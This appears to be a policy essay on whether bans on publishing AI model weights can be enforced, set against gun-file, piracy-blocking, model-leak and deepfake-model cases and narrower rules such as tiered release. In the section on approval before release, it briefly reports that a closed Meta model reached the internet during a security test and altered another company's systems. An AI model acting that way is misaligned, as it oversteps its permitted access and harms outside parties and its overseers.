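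The Liberator order came after publication, so it tested whether a government can recall a file. A ban on publishing weights would apply earlier, while the developer might still hold the only copies. The case is therefore better evidence about what happens after a leak than about whether a ban would prevent one.

*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that the legal dispute continued after the company settled with the federal government. New Jersey's attorney general threatened legal action in July 2018. That November, the state made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in New Jersey who was not registered or licensed as a gun manufacturer. According to *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, the company responded by taking the files off its website. It put them back in 2020 with a screening system that blocks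 people outside the United States and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

So a single state changed how a Texas publisher behaved while the publisher was fighting it in court, even though copies remained available elsewhere. A developer of open weights could screen downloaders in the same way, but it would then no longer be publishing to everyone.

The appeals court ruled against the company in February 2026. It held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive use, and that the company had not described its files in enough detail to show that they had any. In April the court refused to rehear the case, as Knapp (2026) reports in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. In September the Supreme Court told New Jersey to respond to the company's petition, as Edwards (2026) reports in *SCOTUS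 Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*.

### Shutting and blocking pirate sites

Megaupload was a storage service that people used mainly to share pirated films and other files. It held 25 petabytes of data and accounted for about 4% of the world's internet traffic. In January 2012, the US government seized its servers, and within days none of the files were available. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) compares film sales in 12 countries. In the month before the shutdown, the share of internet users who visited Megaupload or its sister site ranged from under 2% in the United States to 17% in Spain. Digital sales and rentals of films rose more where Megaupload had been more popular. The paper estimates that the shutdown raised the studios' digital film revenue by 6.5% to 8.5% over the next 18 weeks.

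Blocking a site is a weaker measure, because the files stay online and internet providers only stop their customers from reaching a particular address. British courts ordered the largest providers, which had 98% of the market, to block the Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared, for each round, people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never used them. Both groups saw the same advertisements and new releases, so if the frequent users changed their habits more, the block was probably the reason.

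After the Pirate Bay was blocked, its users turned more often to other pirate sites and to services that can get around blocks, and they did not make lasting increases in their use of legal sites. Larger rounds of blocking worked better. In 2014, visits to the blocked sites fell by 88%, and their former users also visited other pirate sites less. The same people used paid streaming sites 7% to 12% more than they otherwise would have. Because they had used those sites little before, the increase was roughly one extra visit every four to six months.

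Researchers have since found similar effects elsewhere. *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025) examines the closure of MegafilmesHD, a Brazilian site that collected links to pirated films stored on other sites. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* describes a study of later blocks in India and Brazil.

| Action | Legal use by affected people | Use of other pirate sites |
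|---|---|---|
| 1 site blocked, UK, 2012 | No lasting change | Rose |
| 19 sites blocked, UK, 2013 | Up 8% | Fell for storage sites, but not for file-sharing sites |
| 53 sites blocked, UK, 2014 | Up 7–12% | Fell |
| 1 site shut, Brazil, 2015 | Netflix visits up 6% | Up 20% for similar sites |
| 380 sites blocked, India, 2019 | Up 8.1% | No clear change |
| 173 sites blocked, India, 2020 | Up 3.1% | No clear change |
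| 174 sites blocked, Brazil, 2021 | Up 5.2% | Rose |

Danaher and colleagues think blocking many sites works because it makes piracy less convenient. People who lose one site probably know another, but if they lose twenty, they have to find a new one, learn to use it and risk downloading a virus. The 2013 results support this explanation over the alternative, that the blocks frightened people. Fear should have reduced visits to every kind of pirate site, but visits fell only at the storage sites, which people often reached through link sites that were now blocked.

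These studies cover only a few months, and TorrentFreak mentions research that found the effects wore off, on Germany's Kino.to and on more than two dozen sites in Italy. Music sales in Sweden rose by 36% after a tougher copyright law in 2009, then returned to normal within about six months as enforcement slackened. The film industry's trade association gives money to the university programme behind the American studies, though the researchers say it has no control over their work.

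A ban that made Hugging Face delete its copies of model weights would resemble the Megaupload shutdown, except that many users would already have their own copies. An order to block a foreign download site would resemble the British measures. The piracy results suggest that ordinary users would be more likely to give up if the law covered most convenient sources at once. In the studies, a move to paid services counts as a success. Under a ban on weights, the same move would bring closed developers more customers, which is one of the outcomes critics object to.

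### Whether one copy is enough

The AI reporter Tony Peng and MacCarthy, who quotes him, disagree about whether leaks make a ban pointless. Peng argues that an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download" the weights. MacCarthy, who wants bans only on models that fail a safety assessment, replies that imperfect enforcement is no argument against a rule. Governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material although some people break those laws, and he thinks the public is safer for it.

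Each side is right about a different kind of harm. Some harms, such as cheap fraud or fake sexual images of classmates, grow with the number of people who misuse a model. A ban that keeps the model from most of those people prevents much of the harm, even if copies circulate. MacCarthy's examples mostly involve this type of harm. Each infringing download may cost a sale, and each viewing of an abuse image hurts the victim again. People can copy a file a thousand times for free, but not a gun, so the Liberator files are a closer comparison for weights than guns are.

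Even for these harms, it matters who gives up. In the British data for 2014, about 4% of the panel made roughly 70% of the visits to the sites that were later blocked. If the most active misusers of a model were also the most persistent, a ban could stop nine people in ten and still leave most of the harm. The piracy figures are somewhat encouraging, because the heaviest users' visits to pirate sites of all kinds fell from about 264 a month to about 78. Part of that fall would probably have happened anyway, since people whose use is unusually high in one period tend to be closer to average in the next. The heaviest users also still visited pirate sites far more often than legal ones.

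Other harms need only one person with a copy, such as the release of an engineered virus. Suppose that *n* groups want to do this, that each has a chance *q* of getting the weights, and that a group with the weights succeeds with probability *s*. If the groups act independently, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *q* × *s*)^*n*

The table uses invented numbers to compare free access (*q* = 1) with a ban that leaves each of 20 groups a 10% chance of getting the weights.

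| Chance that a group with the weights succeeds | Risk of a catastrophe without a ban | Risk with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 88% |
| 10% | 88% | 18% |
| 1% | 18% | 2% |

If anyone with the weights would certainly succeed, a ban that stops 90% of the groups hardly helps. But if success is difficult even with the weights, the same ban removes nearly nine tenths of the risk, although about two of the 20 groups still get a copy. So even if one copy would be enough, a ban can be useful unless the people who still get copies are likely to succeed.

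The 10% figure is probably too favourable to a ban. In the British study, visits to the sites blocked in 2014 fell to about 12% of their earlier level, but most of the visitors only wanted to watch a film and could pay for Netflix instead. A group planning mass murder would try harder and would have no legal alternative. The groups best able to get forbidden weights may also be the most likely to succeed with them. If a foreign developer published an equally capable model, all 20 groups could get it, and the ban would not reduce the risk in any row.

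MacCarthy's reply therefore refutes the claim that any leak makes a ban worthless, but it does not show that a particular ban does more good than harm. The encryption controls had some effect, but they heavily burdened the companies and customers who obeyed them. US officials must already consider both the effectiveness and the burden of controls before imposing them on an emerging technology. According to Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, they must consider the technology's development abroad, how controls would affect American development, and how well controls would limit the technology's spread. Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would fail this test, but that officials should keep reviewing the question as the technology changes.

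### How weights differ from earlier files

Large files spread more slowly. Danaher and Smith note that film piracy lagged behind music piracy for this reason, until file-sharing technology improved in the mid-2000s. At 100 megabits per second, the published files of the smaller gpt-oss model (about 14 gigabytes) would take about 18 minutes to download, while Kimi K3 (about 1.4 terabytes) would take 31 hours. Fewer volunteers would store and share a file that large, but a 31-hour download would not stop an intelligence agency or a criminal gang.

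A pirated film also plays on almost any computer, but most people with an illegal copy of Kimi K3 would have to rent hardware from companies that the authorities can reach. A ban on the largest models might therefore be easier to enforce than film copyright. A ban on models that fit on a laptop would be much harder to enforce.

The difficulty of making a replacement may matter more than either of these. A few skilled programmers could write a strong encryption program from published mathematics, which helps explain why Hoffman and colleagues found so many foreign products. Very few organisations can train a model near the frontier. If every country where they work adopted the same ban, the supply of new open models at that level could largely stop. An American ban alone would leave Chinese developers free to supply them. Reinsch similarly writes that leaks of controlled technology did little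 harm when the United States had no hostile competitor close behind it, but can do a lot now, particularly in AI.

Models also age much faster than the earlier files did. The encryption in PGP stayed strong for many years, and the Liberator files still produce the same pistol. A leaked model soon falls behind newer ones, so people evading a ban would need a steady supply of new leaks or foreign releases to keep up. This strengthens the case for a ban as a protection against hacking, where attackers have to beat defences that keep improving. It helps the case less in biology, because a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus would still be able to do so years later, unless vaccines and other protections had improved.

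## Leaks, relocation and compliance in AI since 2023

Leaks and foreign releases have supplied people with new models since 2023, although no country has broadly banned publishing weights. The restrictions people got around were milder, such as licence terms, hosting sites' rules and employers' policies. A law with real penalties might deter more people, but it might also make the rest harder to detect.

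### Hidden copying

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. A week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. CyberScoop reported that copies quickly spread across the internet. Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies on March 6, and on March 20 it sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice about a program for downloading the weights. Both sites complied, but people could still get them through file-sharing networks.

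Research institutions were more careful than the forum's users. Stanford researchers fine-tuned a small LLaMA model to make Alpaca, but withheld its weights while they talked to Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article on the leak, called it ironic that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright. Critics expect a ban to produce the same split between people who comply and people who don't.

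Some commentators predicted that the leak would lead to more sophisticated spam. Any such effect would be hard to isolate, because Meta published Llama 2 about four and a half months later, that July, under a licence that allowed many commercial uses.

In January 2024, a model nicknamed Miqu appeared online. The French company Mistral had built it from Llama 2 for a few early customers. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes the chief executive as saying that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of one customer had leaked it. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that the model matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most early tests by users. The copy carried a watermark, which might help a developer trace a leak but cannot take the leaked model out of circulation.

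The Miqu leak shows a risk of licensing copies of model weights, one of the closest substitutes for publishing them. Each copy gives another group of employees the chance to leak the weights.

Withdrawing a published model has also failed. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. Several people had already downloaded and reposted it, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* mentions an alleged leak of Llama 3.1 405B that July, a day before Meta published the model.

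In all four cases, the developer had already given the weights to outsiders or was about to, so none involved the theft of weights that a company meant to keep on its own servers. Fortune (2026) reported a different kind of leak at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group had been using Claude Mythos Preview since its release. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. Only about 40 companies had permission to use the model, but a security executive told Fortune that thousands of their employees probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. The group could use the model but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

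The largest body of evidence on copying concerns image models. People share these models on the site Civitai, mostly as adapters, small add-on files that change what a published model draws. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 files on the site and found that 15% imitated real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted more than 34,000 such models, nearly all on Civitai, with over 15 million downloads since November 2022.

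In May 2025, Civitai banned AI models of real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would hamper the making of non-consensual sexual images, at least for a time. The site deleted at least 50,000 models, but users had organised to save them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) adds that some stayed there for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them. About a tenth of the deleted models therefore reappeared on Hugging Face, and the share that survived somewhere was probably higher, since people could also keep private copies or post them elsewhere.

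A later, broader study, *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), counted 23,947 image models with descriptions that advertised uses forbidden or restricted by the eight sites it covered or by similar sites. Most involved sexual content, and more than a third involved intellectual property infringement. The count treats versions and copies as separate models, and 41% were copies that one site had taken from another. Some models remained available through an archive after their original sites had banned them. *Monet* gives their share as about 12%, once of all the models and once of the archive's, so the number is either about 2,900 or about 1,000.

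The copying can be very fast. Civitai tightened its safety rules on April 23, 2025. Of the models in Wang and colleagues' count that the archive added that month, 79% came from Civitai on April 24. The tighter rules also did little to discourage new models on Civitai, where the number fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied an anonymous message board where people ask others to make sexual images of someone without that person's consent. Over 41 days in early 2026, they found links to 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual, and nearly all the links led to one archive. Of the models shared through it, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available to download. Cui and colleagues conclude that hosting sites should put more effort into preventing publication than into deleting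 models afterwards.

Their figure shows that removal often fails, but it can't be used to estimate how often removal works, because they collected only working links and so missed any model that had vanished everywhere. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues measured how many casual users gave up, and casual users were the group most affected by the British blocks on pirate sites. A determined minority can still do a lot of harm. One person on the message board had made 780 of the 24,105 images and videos that Cui and colleagues identified.

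These cases are a poor guide to how a ban would work for the largest language models. Most adapters are small enough for a hobbyist to store thousands of them, which isn't feasible with a model the size of Kimi K3. Wang and colleagues also identified 7,372 developers of the models they counted, and a ban would be much easier to enforce on frontier models because only a few organisations can train them.

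### Moving abroad

Since 2025, the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese companies, as Ferrari (2026) points out in *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. American companies published less of their best work while Chinese companies published more. This shift happened without an American ban and without developers emigrating, although it resembles the move abroad that critics say a ban would cause.

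Meta is the clearest American example of a company that pulled back from publishing weights without a law requiring it. It released its last Llama models in April 2025 and never released Behemoth, a larger Llama model it had announced. A year later, it replaced Llama in its own chatbots with a new model, Muse Spark.

Some Chinese companies have begun publishing model weights they would once have kept closed, while others have become more restrictive. Baidu had kept its models closed but began publishing the weights of some of its best ones, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Alibaba kept its largest models closed from late 2025, while still publishing smaller ones. In July 2026 it said it would publish Qwen3.8-Max, days after President Xi Jinping urged countries to embrace open-source AI. The timing suggests that political encouragement played a part, but Alibaba may instead have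 been responding to Moonshot, a competitor that had announced Kimi K3 that week.

Cost partly explains why Chinese developers publish their weights. IAPP's *A view from DC* argues that China cannot afford enough computing power to serve the world from its own data centres, and that publishing weights passes the cost of running the models to users abroad. Moonshot's shortage of capacity after it launched Kimi K3 fits this account. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, also describe openness as a response to a shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese founders say has left the country about two years behind the United States. They add that Chinese chipmakers can design their hardware around published models.

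American controls on chip exports presumably worsen that shortage. If so, regulation did encourage open releases in China, but those rules restricted hardware, not model weights.

Ferrari also blames private contracts. He argues that Chinese companies face little enforcement when they ignore American developers' terms against distillation, while Western developers of open models obey those terms and have to learn from Chinese models instead. His example is Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that the American company Thinking Machines Lab published in July 2026. The company disclosed that some of Inkling's training drew on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Inkling was the strongest Western open model at the time but trailed the Chinese ones.

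Whether companies keep publishing weights probably depends most on their commercial strategy. Habibi found that developers became less likely to publish a model the further that model was ahead of the best open one. A Chinese company that publishes to win customers while it is behind may therefore stop once it catches up, regardless of the law.

Relocation by developers is still a prediction. Hoefer (2025), in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, warned that sweeping American controls could push companies and universities to move research abroad, but he gave no example of one that had. Users can switch models far more easily than laboratories can move. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* predicts that restricting American releases would send the world's users to Chinese models without slowing China's progress. This prediction is safer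 than Hoefer's because people around the world already use Chinese models.

It assumes that China keeps publishing. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi praised openness but demanded in the same speech that AI remain secure and controllable, and concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. That summer, officials held talks with AI companies that covered open-weight as well as closed models, according to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*. Cheung and Wang expect three tiers, with free release for basic models, a security review for frontier models, and domestic use only for the most sensitive. The October draft, with its automatic licences, is milder.

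If the United States and China both stopped new releases near the frontier, evasion would become much harder. Developers in other countries, such as Mistral in France and SK Telecom in South Korea, could keep releasing models, but these would probably be weaker. They could build on Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are already public. The best open models would therefore stay at least as capable as they are now but improve more slowly.

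The risk of leaks under the Chinese rule would depend on what kind of access it allowed. If Beijing let Chinese companies download the country's most sensitive models for domestic use, it would be repeating Meta's arrangement for LLaMA, which lasted a week before the weights leaked. Allowing only hosted access would leave fewer copies to leak.

Each government would also be tempted to break the agreement. Just Security argues that the country whose open models the world builds on will gain revenue and influence over technical standards. If both had stopped publishing, the first to resume could win most of the users. But neither could resume openly without the other noticing. This makes the agreement easier to monitor than one about secret research, although a government could still release a model and claim it had leaked.

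### Obeying

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, argued in June 2026 that a government could stop companies from using or hosting open models even if individuals kept copies.

Companies' behaviour so far mostly supports him. Hugging Face and GitHub removed the LLaMA material when Meta asked. Civitai gave up a popular category of models largely because payment companies objected. Anthropic switched off two models within hours of an order it considered unjustified. Other companies campaigned against restrictions in July 2026, which they would have had little reason to do if they had expected to ignore them.

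A government may not need a formal ban to stop companies from using a model. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists other measures that US officials have considered against Chinese models, including warning letters from financial regulators, disclosure rules and summonses to hostile congressional hearings. A bank that gets such a letter might well drop the model, even though no law forbids using it.

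Some companies might still break the rule secretly. Cursor's use of a Moonshot model stayed hidden for a time even though it was legal. A company breaking the rule would hide it more carefully, but its employees could expose it, and most businesses could buy a legal alternative.

Official action against DeepSeek is a weak test of Mollick's argument because nearly all of it concerned the company's app. In 2025, Germany's data protection authority found that the app unlawfully sent users' data to China, and asked Apple and Google to remove it from their stores. Italy's regulator barred DeepSeek from processing Italians' data. Australia and several US agencies banned the app from official devices. As Ferrari explains, someone who runs DeepSeek's published weights on their own hardware sends no data to China, so these measures did not address that use. US government testers downloaded the weights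 in 2025 and ran them on their own servers. In June 2026, Microsoft said it was considering a version of DeepSeek V4, hosted on its own cloud, for one of its products.

The DeepSeek measures show that governments are willing to restrict a hosted service from a particular country. They provide little evidence about whether companies would obey a ban on using weights, because companies remained free to use the weights. Ferrari also gives no figures on how many officials stopped using the app.

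Workplace bans offer some evidence about individual compliance. The research firm Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025, and Gomes reports that 69% of their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Gartner expects such use to cause security or compliance incidents at more than 40% of companies by 2030.

Gartner's 69% is the share of organisations that suspect or have evidence of rule-breaking, not the share of employees who break the rule. If only one employee in a thousand breaks the rule, an organisation with 2,000 employees has about an 86% chance of containing at least one offender. Gartner's result could therefore occur whether disobedience is widespread or very rare.

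The survey also asked about public chatbots, which anyone can open in a browser. To run a large open-weight model at work, an employee would need expensive hardware that the employer would probably notice, though a small model on a laptop would be harder to spot. The result still adds to Mollick's argument, because a company, like a country, can obey a ban while some of its people do not.

People will risk prison to smuggle AI chips when the reward is large, and demand for forbidden AI technology is strong enough to support organised crime. The United States restricts exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. Gomes reports that by December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of these chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, more than three times as many as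 SK Telecom's group used to train A.X K1.

Chips and files differ in ways that point in opposite directions for a ban on weights:

- A smuggler has to buy and ship every chip, and customs officers who seize a shipment reduce the supply. Copying a file costs almost nothing, and deleting one copy leaves all the others.
- Smugglers earn money because chips stay scarce. Once a model has leaked, anyone can give it away, so there is little profit in selling it. But profit may not be necessary, since whoever posted LLaMA gave it away for nothing.
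- A chip works for whoever owns it, whereas the weights of a very large model are useless without many chips. Controls on hardware can therefore limit what people do with illegal copies, especially in a country that struggles to buy chips legally.

The smuggling case is good evidence of motive, but it cannot show how many people would obtain banned weights. The LLaMA and Civitai cases are closer comparisons for that question.

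### Which forms of evasion a ban would reduce

A ban on new releases would affect each response differently.

| Response | What has happened | What remains a prediction | Likely effect of a ban on new releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking restricted weights | LLaMA in 2023 and Miqu in 2024 | Theft from a leading developer's own servers | Could increase if developers sell more licensed copies |
| Re-posting removed models | More than 5,000 of Civitai's deleted models on Hugging Face | The same for a forbidden model near the frontier | Falls for new models, because there is no public copy to save |
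| Turning to foreign releases | Wide use of Chinese models, without any ban | Developers moving abroad to publish | Increases unless the main foreign developers stop too |
| Ignoring rules at work | Employees using prohibited chatbots | Companies secretly running banned weights | Falls only as the available models become outdated |

A ban would work best against re-posting. People were able to save Civitai's models only because the site had already published them. This supports Cui and colleagues' advice to act before publication, and it is the strongest evidence for a ban since 2023.

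Acting early enough is difficult, however. Of the models in Wang and colleagues' count that name their base model, 79% use one of three families, all of which belong to or descend from the Stable Diffusion line. A ban that stopped the first Stable Diffusion release in 2022 might have prevented much of this misuse, along with a great deal of harmless art. A ban today would leave those base models in circulation, and people could keep making new adapters for them.

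## How narrower rules compare with a class-wide ban

A government can act before people have copies of a model without banning publication of the whole class. It could require developers to test each model before release, or to limit who receives the weights. It could also leave publication unrestricted and regulate the companies that host models or the chips that run them. The objections to a ban matter only if one of these rules does better than a ban on four points: how closely it fits the risk, which uses it preserves, whose power it increases and how easily people can evade it.

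### Approval before release

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses three American agencies as examples of how to approve AI models. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design of an aircraft and, separately, the manufacture of copies. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug through laboratory research, human trials and a review, and keeps monitoring it after it goes on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it. For AI, Mark and Scher consider approval before training, before publishing weights and before opening hosted access.

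The comparison with drugs does not hold after approval. The FDA can act against an approved drug that proves harmful, and a regulator could do the same with a hosted model. But nobody can recall published weights, so a decision to approve their release has to rest entirely on evidence gathered beforehand.

Three proposals in Congress would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None was law in early December 2026. They differ in how much they would require:

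- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

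All three would leave stronger state laws in place, whereas a Senate draft from September would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Officials would have little control over open weights if the law let developers release them before review. MONITOR's approval requirement, if it applied to open weights, would in effect require developers to get a licence before publishing. Liability could also discourage publication if courts held developers responsible for copies modified by strangers, because developers cannot track or correct those copies.

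Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as effectively a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach, but that approach exempts at least some open models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported on August 5 that the White House's voluntary review left out open-weight models from US companies, and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. MacCarthy understood the exemption to cover Chinese models too. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the public still did not know which models were covered. Officials could therefore narrow or end the exemption without announcing it. If Congress wrote the current approach into law, it would have to decide whether to keep the exemption.

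MacCarthy argues against the exemption by comparing two versions of one Meta model. During a security test, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's internal systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption, 1.2 would get less government scrutiny than 1.1, even though Meta could switch off 1.1 but could never withdraw 1.2 after publishing its weights. That is hard to defend on safety grounds, though the exemption does spare small open developers the cost of a review.

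### Release in tiers

Tiered release allows options between approving and refusing publication. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the model because the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips out its safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer gives the model to vetted researchers, offers hosted access or releases it in stages while evaluation continues. In the red zone, the developer suspends release.

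Under narrower rules, whether a model is too dangerous to release depends on four things considered together: the settings in which people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model is too dangerous when the risk from the first three exceeds society's ability to withstand it. The same model could therefore be too dangerous this year and acceptable next year, once software companies have fixed the flaws it can exploit. But published weights are immediately available worldwide, so a country with strong defences could approve a release that harms a country without them.

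Tse and colleagues also base the amount of evaluation on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One at the same level needs standard evaluations, and one well below needs only a simplified check. This keeps most costs away from small developers. However, if open models keep trailing by a few months, they could stay in the lighter categories while becoming steadily more dangerous. To address this, developers would periodically review whether the accumulated risk calls for a different threshold.

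The framework's example of staged release is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Selected security firms tested the model first, then more users got hosted access, and Z.ai published the weights after completing its evaluations. Z.ai helped write the framework, so it is citing its own conduct as good practice. The delay gave defenders some time, but Z.ai still published a model that had come close to Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's attack tests. Under a voluntary scheme, the company that wants to publish makes the final decision.

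*Beyond the Binary* proposes giving government AI safety institutes a larger part in setting common thresholds, because formal international standards take too long. It supports common thresholds with an example from mid-2025. Anthropic had flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a possible aid to people seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek's updated R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks, was free for anyone to download. Those benchmarks did not measure the danger that worried Anthropic, but the contrast shows how much depended on each company's own policy.

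For models above the threshold, *Beyond the Binary* suggests downloads for approved researchers and "sandboxes," where people can work with a model without receiving its weights. It accepts that some future models may be too capable for any safe tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

### Duties on hosting providers

A developer that publishes its weights gives up the ability to filter requests and close accounts, but hosting providers can still do both for their own customers. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that firms providing access are often in the best position to act, and wants policymakers to abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims. A law could require hosts to verify large customers, look for signs of attacks and cut off offenders.

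Such duties would suit the largest models, which few people can run at home, but would do nothing about a small model on a laptop. A criminal could also use a foreign host, or rent bare chips and load the weights without telling the chips' owner which model is running.

Hosting duties would preserve nearly every legitimate use, including the hospital server in Magdeburg. The main losses would be privacy and competition. Hosts would have to examine and probably store what customers ask, as some closed providers already do. Strict duties might also drive out some of the smaller hosts whose competition keeps open models cheap.

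### A safe harbour in exchange for releases

A legal safe harbour protects companies from some liability if they meet set conditions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes one that would increase the number of open releases. Leading American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, a laboratory would receive this protection if it committed to publishing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each version passed an independent risk evaluation.

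The schedule is meant to make American releases easier to plan around. The Manhattan Institute says developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies publish weights irregularly. Regular releases would preserve existing uses of open weights and give businesses an American alternative.

The proposal would also let the most powerful closed developers work together more closely. Unless the law limited the protection to security, they might use their meetings to coordinate prices or agree on which customers to refuse. Only laboratories that claim the protection would have to publish anything, so a laboratory that values its secrets more than the protection could choose not to claim it.

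Congress could instead offer a safe harbour from liability. A developer whose model passed specified tests would not have to pay for harm that other people later caused with modified copies. This would remove much of the deterrent in a liability law and reward testing, without requiring developers to get permission to publish. But if a model passed its tests and proved dangerous anyway, victims could no longer recover damages from its developer.

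### Controls on computing power

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. One possible chokepoint is before publication, while the developer has the only copies. After publication, hardware is the main thing left to control.

Chip controls affect training a model much more than running one. Kimi K3's weights fit on about 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. SK Telecom's group used more than fifty times as many chips to train A.X K1, a much smaller model. The smuggling network that the Justice Department broke up moved roughly 5,300 chips, enough to hold nearly 300 copies of K3. Chip controls can therefore slow a country's AI developers, but they are unlikely to keep a well-funded criminal group from running a model that already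 exists.

Chip controls are only loosely targeted at the risk, because hospitals and hackers can use the same chips. They don't forbid any use of published weights, but they make large models more expensive to run wherever chips are scarce. They also give much power to the few governments that control the chip supply.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Fit to risk | Uses preserved | Power created | Room for evasion |
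|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wide ban on publishing | Poor, unless the class is narrow | Old copies, hosted access and legal foreign releases | Closed developers gain customers | Foreign releases and leaks |
| Approval before release | As good as the tests | All uses of models that pass | Officials decide who may publish | Foreign releases and modified versions |
| Tiered release | As good as the tests, with intermediate options | Most, though some only for vetted users | Whoever vets the users | Foreign releases and leaks by vetted users |
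| Hosting duties | Good for misuse through hosts, none for private use | Nearly all | Hosts learn more about customers | Foreign hosts and private hardware |
| Releases in exchange for antitrust protection | Depends on the independent evaluation | All current uses, plus new American models | Large laboratories may cooperate | Laboratories can decline |
| Chip controls | Loose | All, where hardware is available | Governments that control chip supply | Smuggling, rented chips and efficient training |

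Foreign releases would undermine approval systems and tiered rules, just as they would undermine a ban, so the narrower rules are not clearly harder to evade. But they do less harm if evasion makes them ineffective. If a foreign company publishes a dangerous model, an American ban will have stopped harmless domestic releases for little gain, whereas an approval system will have stopped only the models that failed review.

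Requiring approval also gives foreign developers a reason to cooperate. MacCarthy wants to make passing American safety tests a condition of selling in the United States, which he thinks would give the US government more leverage in talks with China. Moonshot might agree to a test to gain access to American customers. A ban on all open weights would give it no such reason to cooperate.

### Costs and gaps in testing

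A safety test costs about the same whether the developer is rich or poor. In its worst-case test of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. If a regulator required a similar test and it cost $2 million, that would add 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion model and 20% to the cost of a $10 million model. Requiring approval could then shift power towards large companies, much as critics say a ban would. Publicly funding the tests or exempting models well below the frontier would reduce this effect.

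Modified versions are harder to regulate. Developers have shared hundreds of thousands of variants of Llama and Qwen, and no agency could examine them all. But exempting them would let someone turn an approved model into a dangerous one and publish it legally. Moonshot's further training of Kimi K3, for example, produced a model that was far better at hacking. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again after any material change in the training data, methods, structure or tools. A law could limit that duty to changes that used a lot of computing power. This would cover K3.1 Pro and exempt most hobbyists, but it would also exempt small amounts of training on dangerous data.

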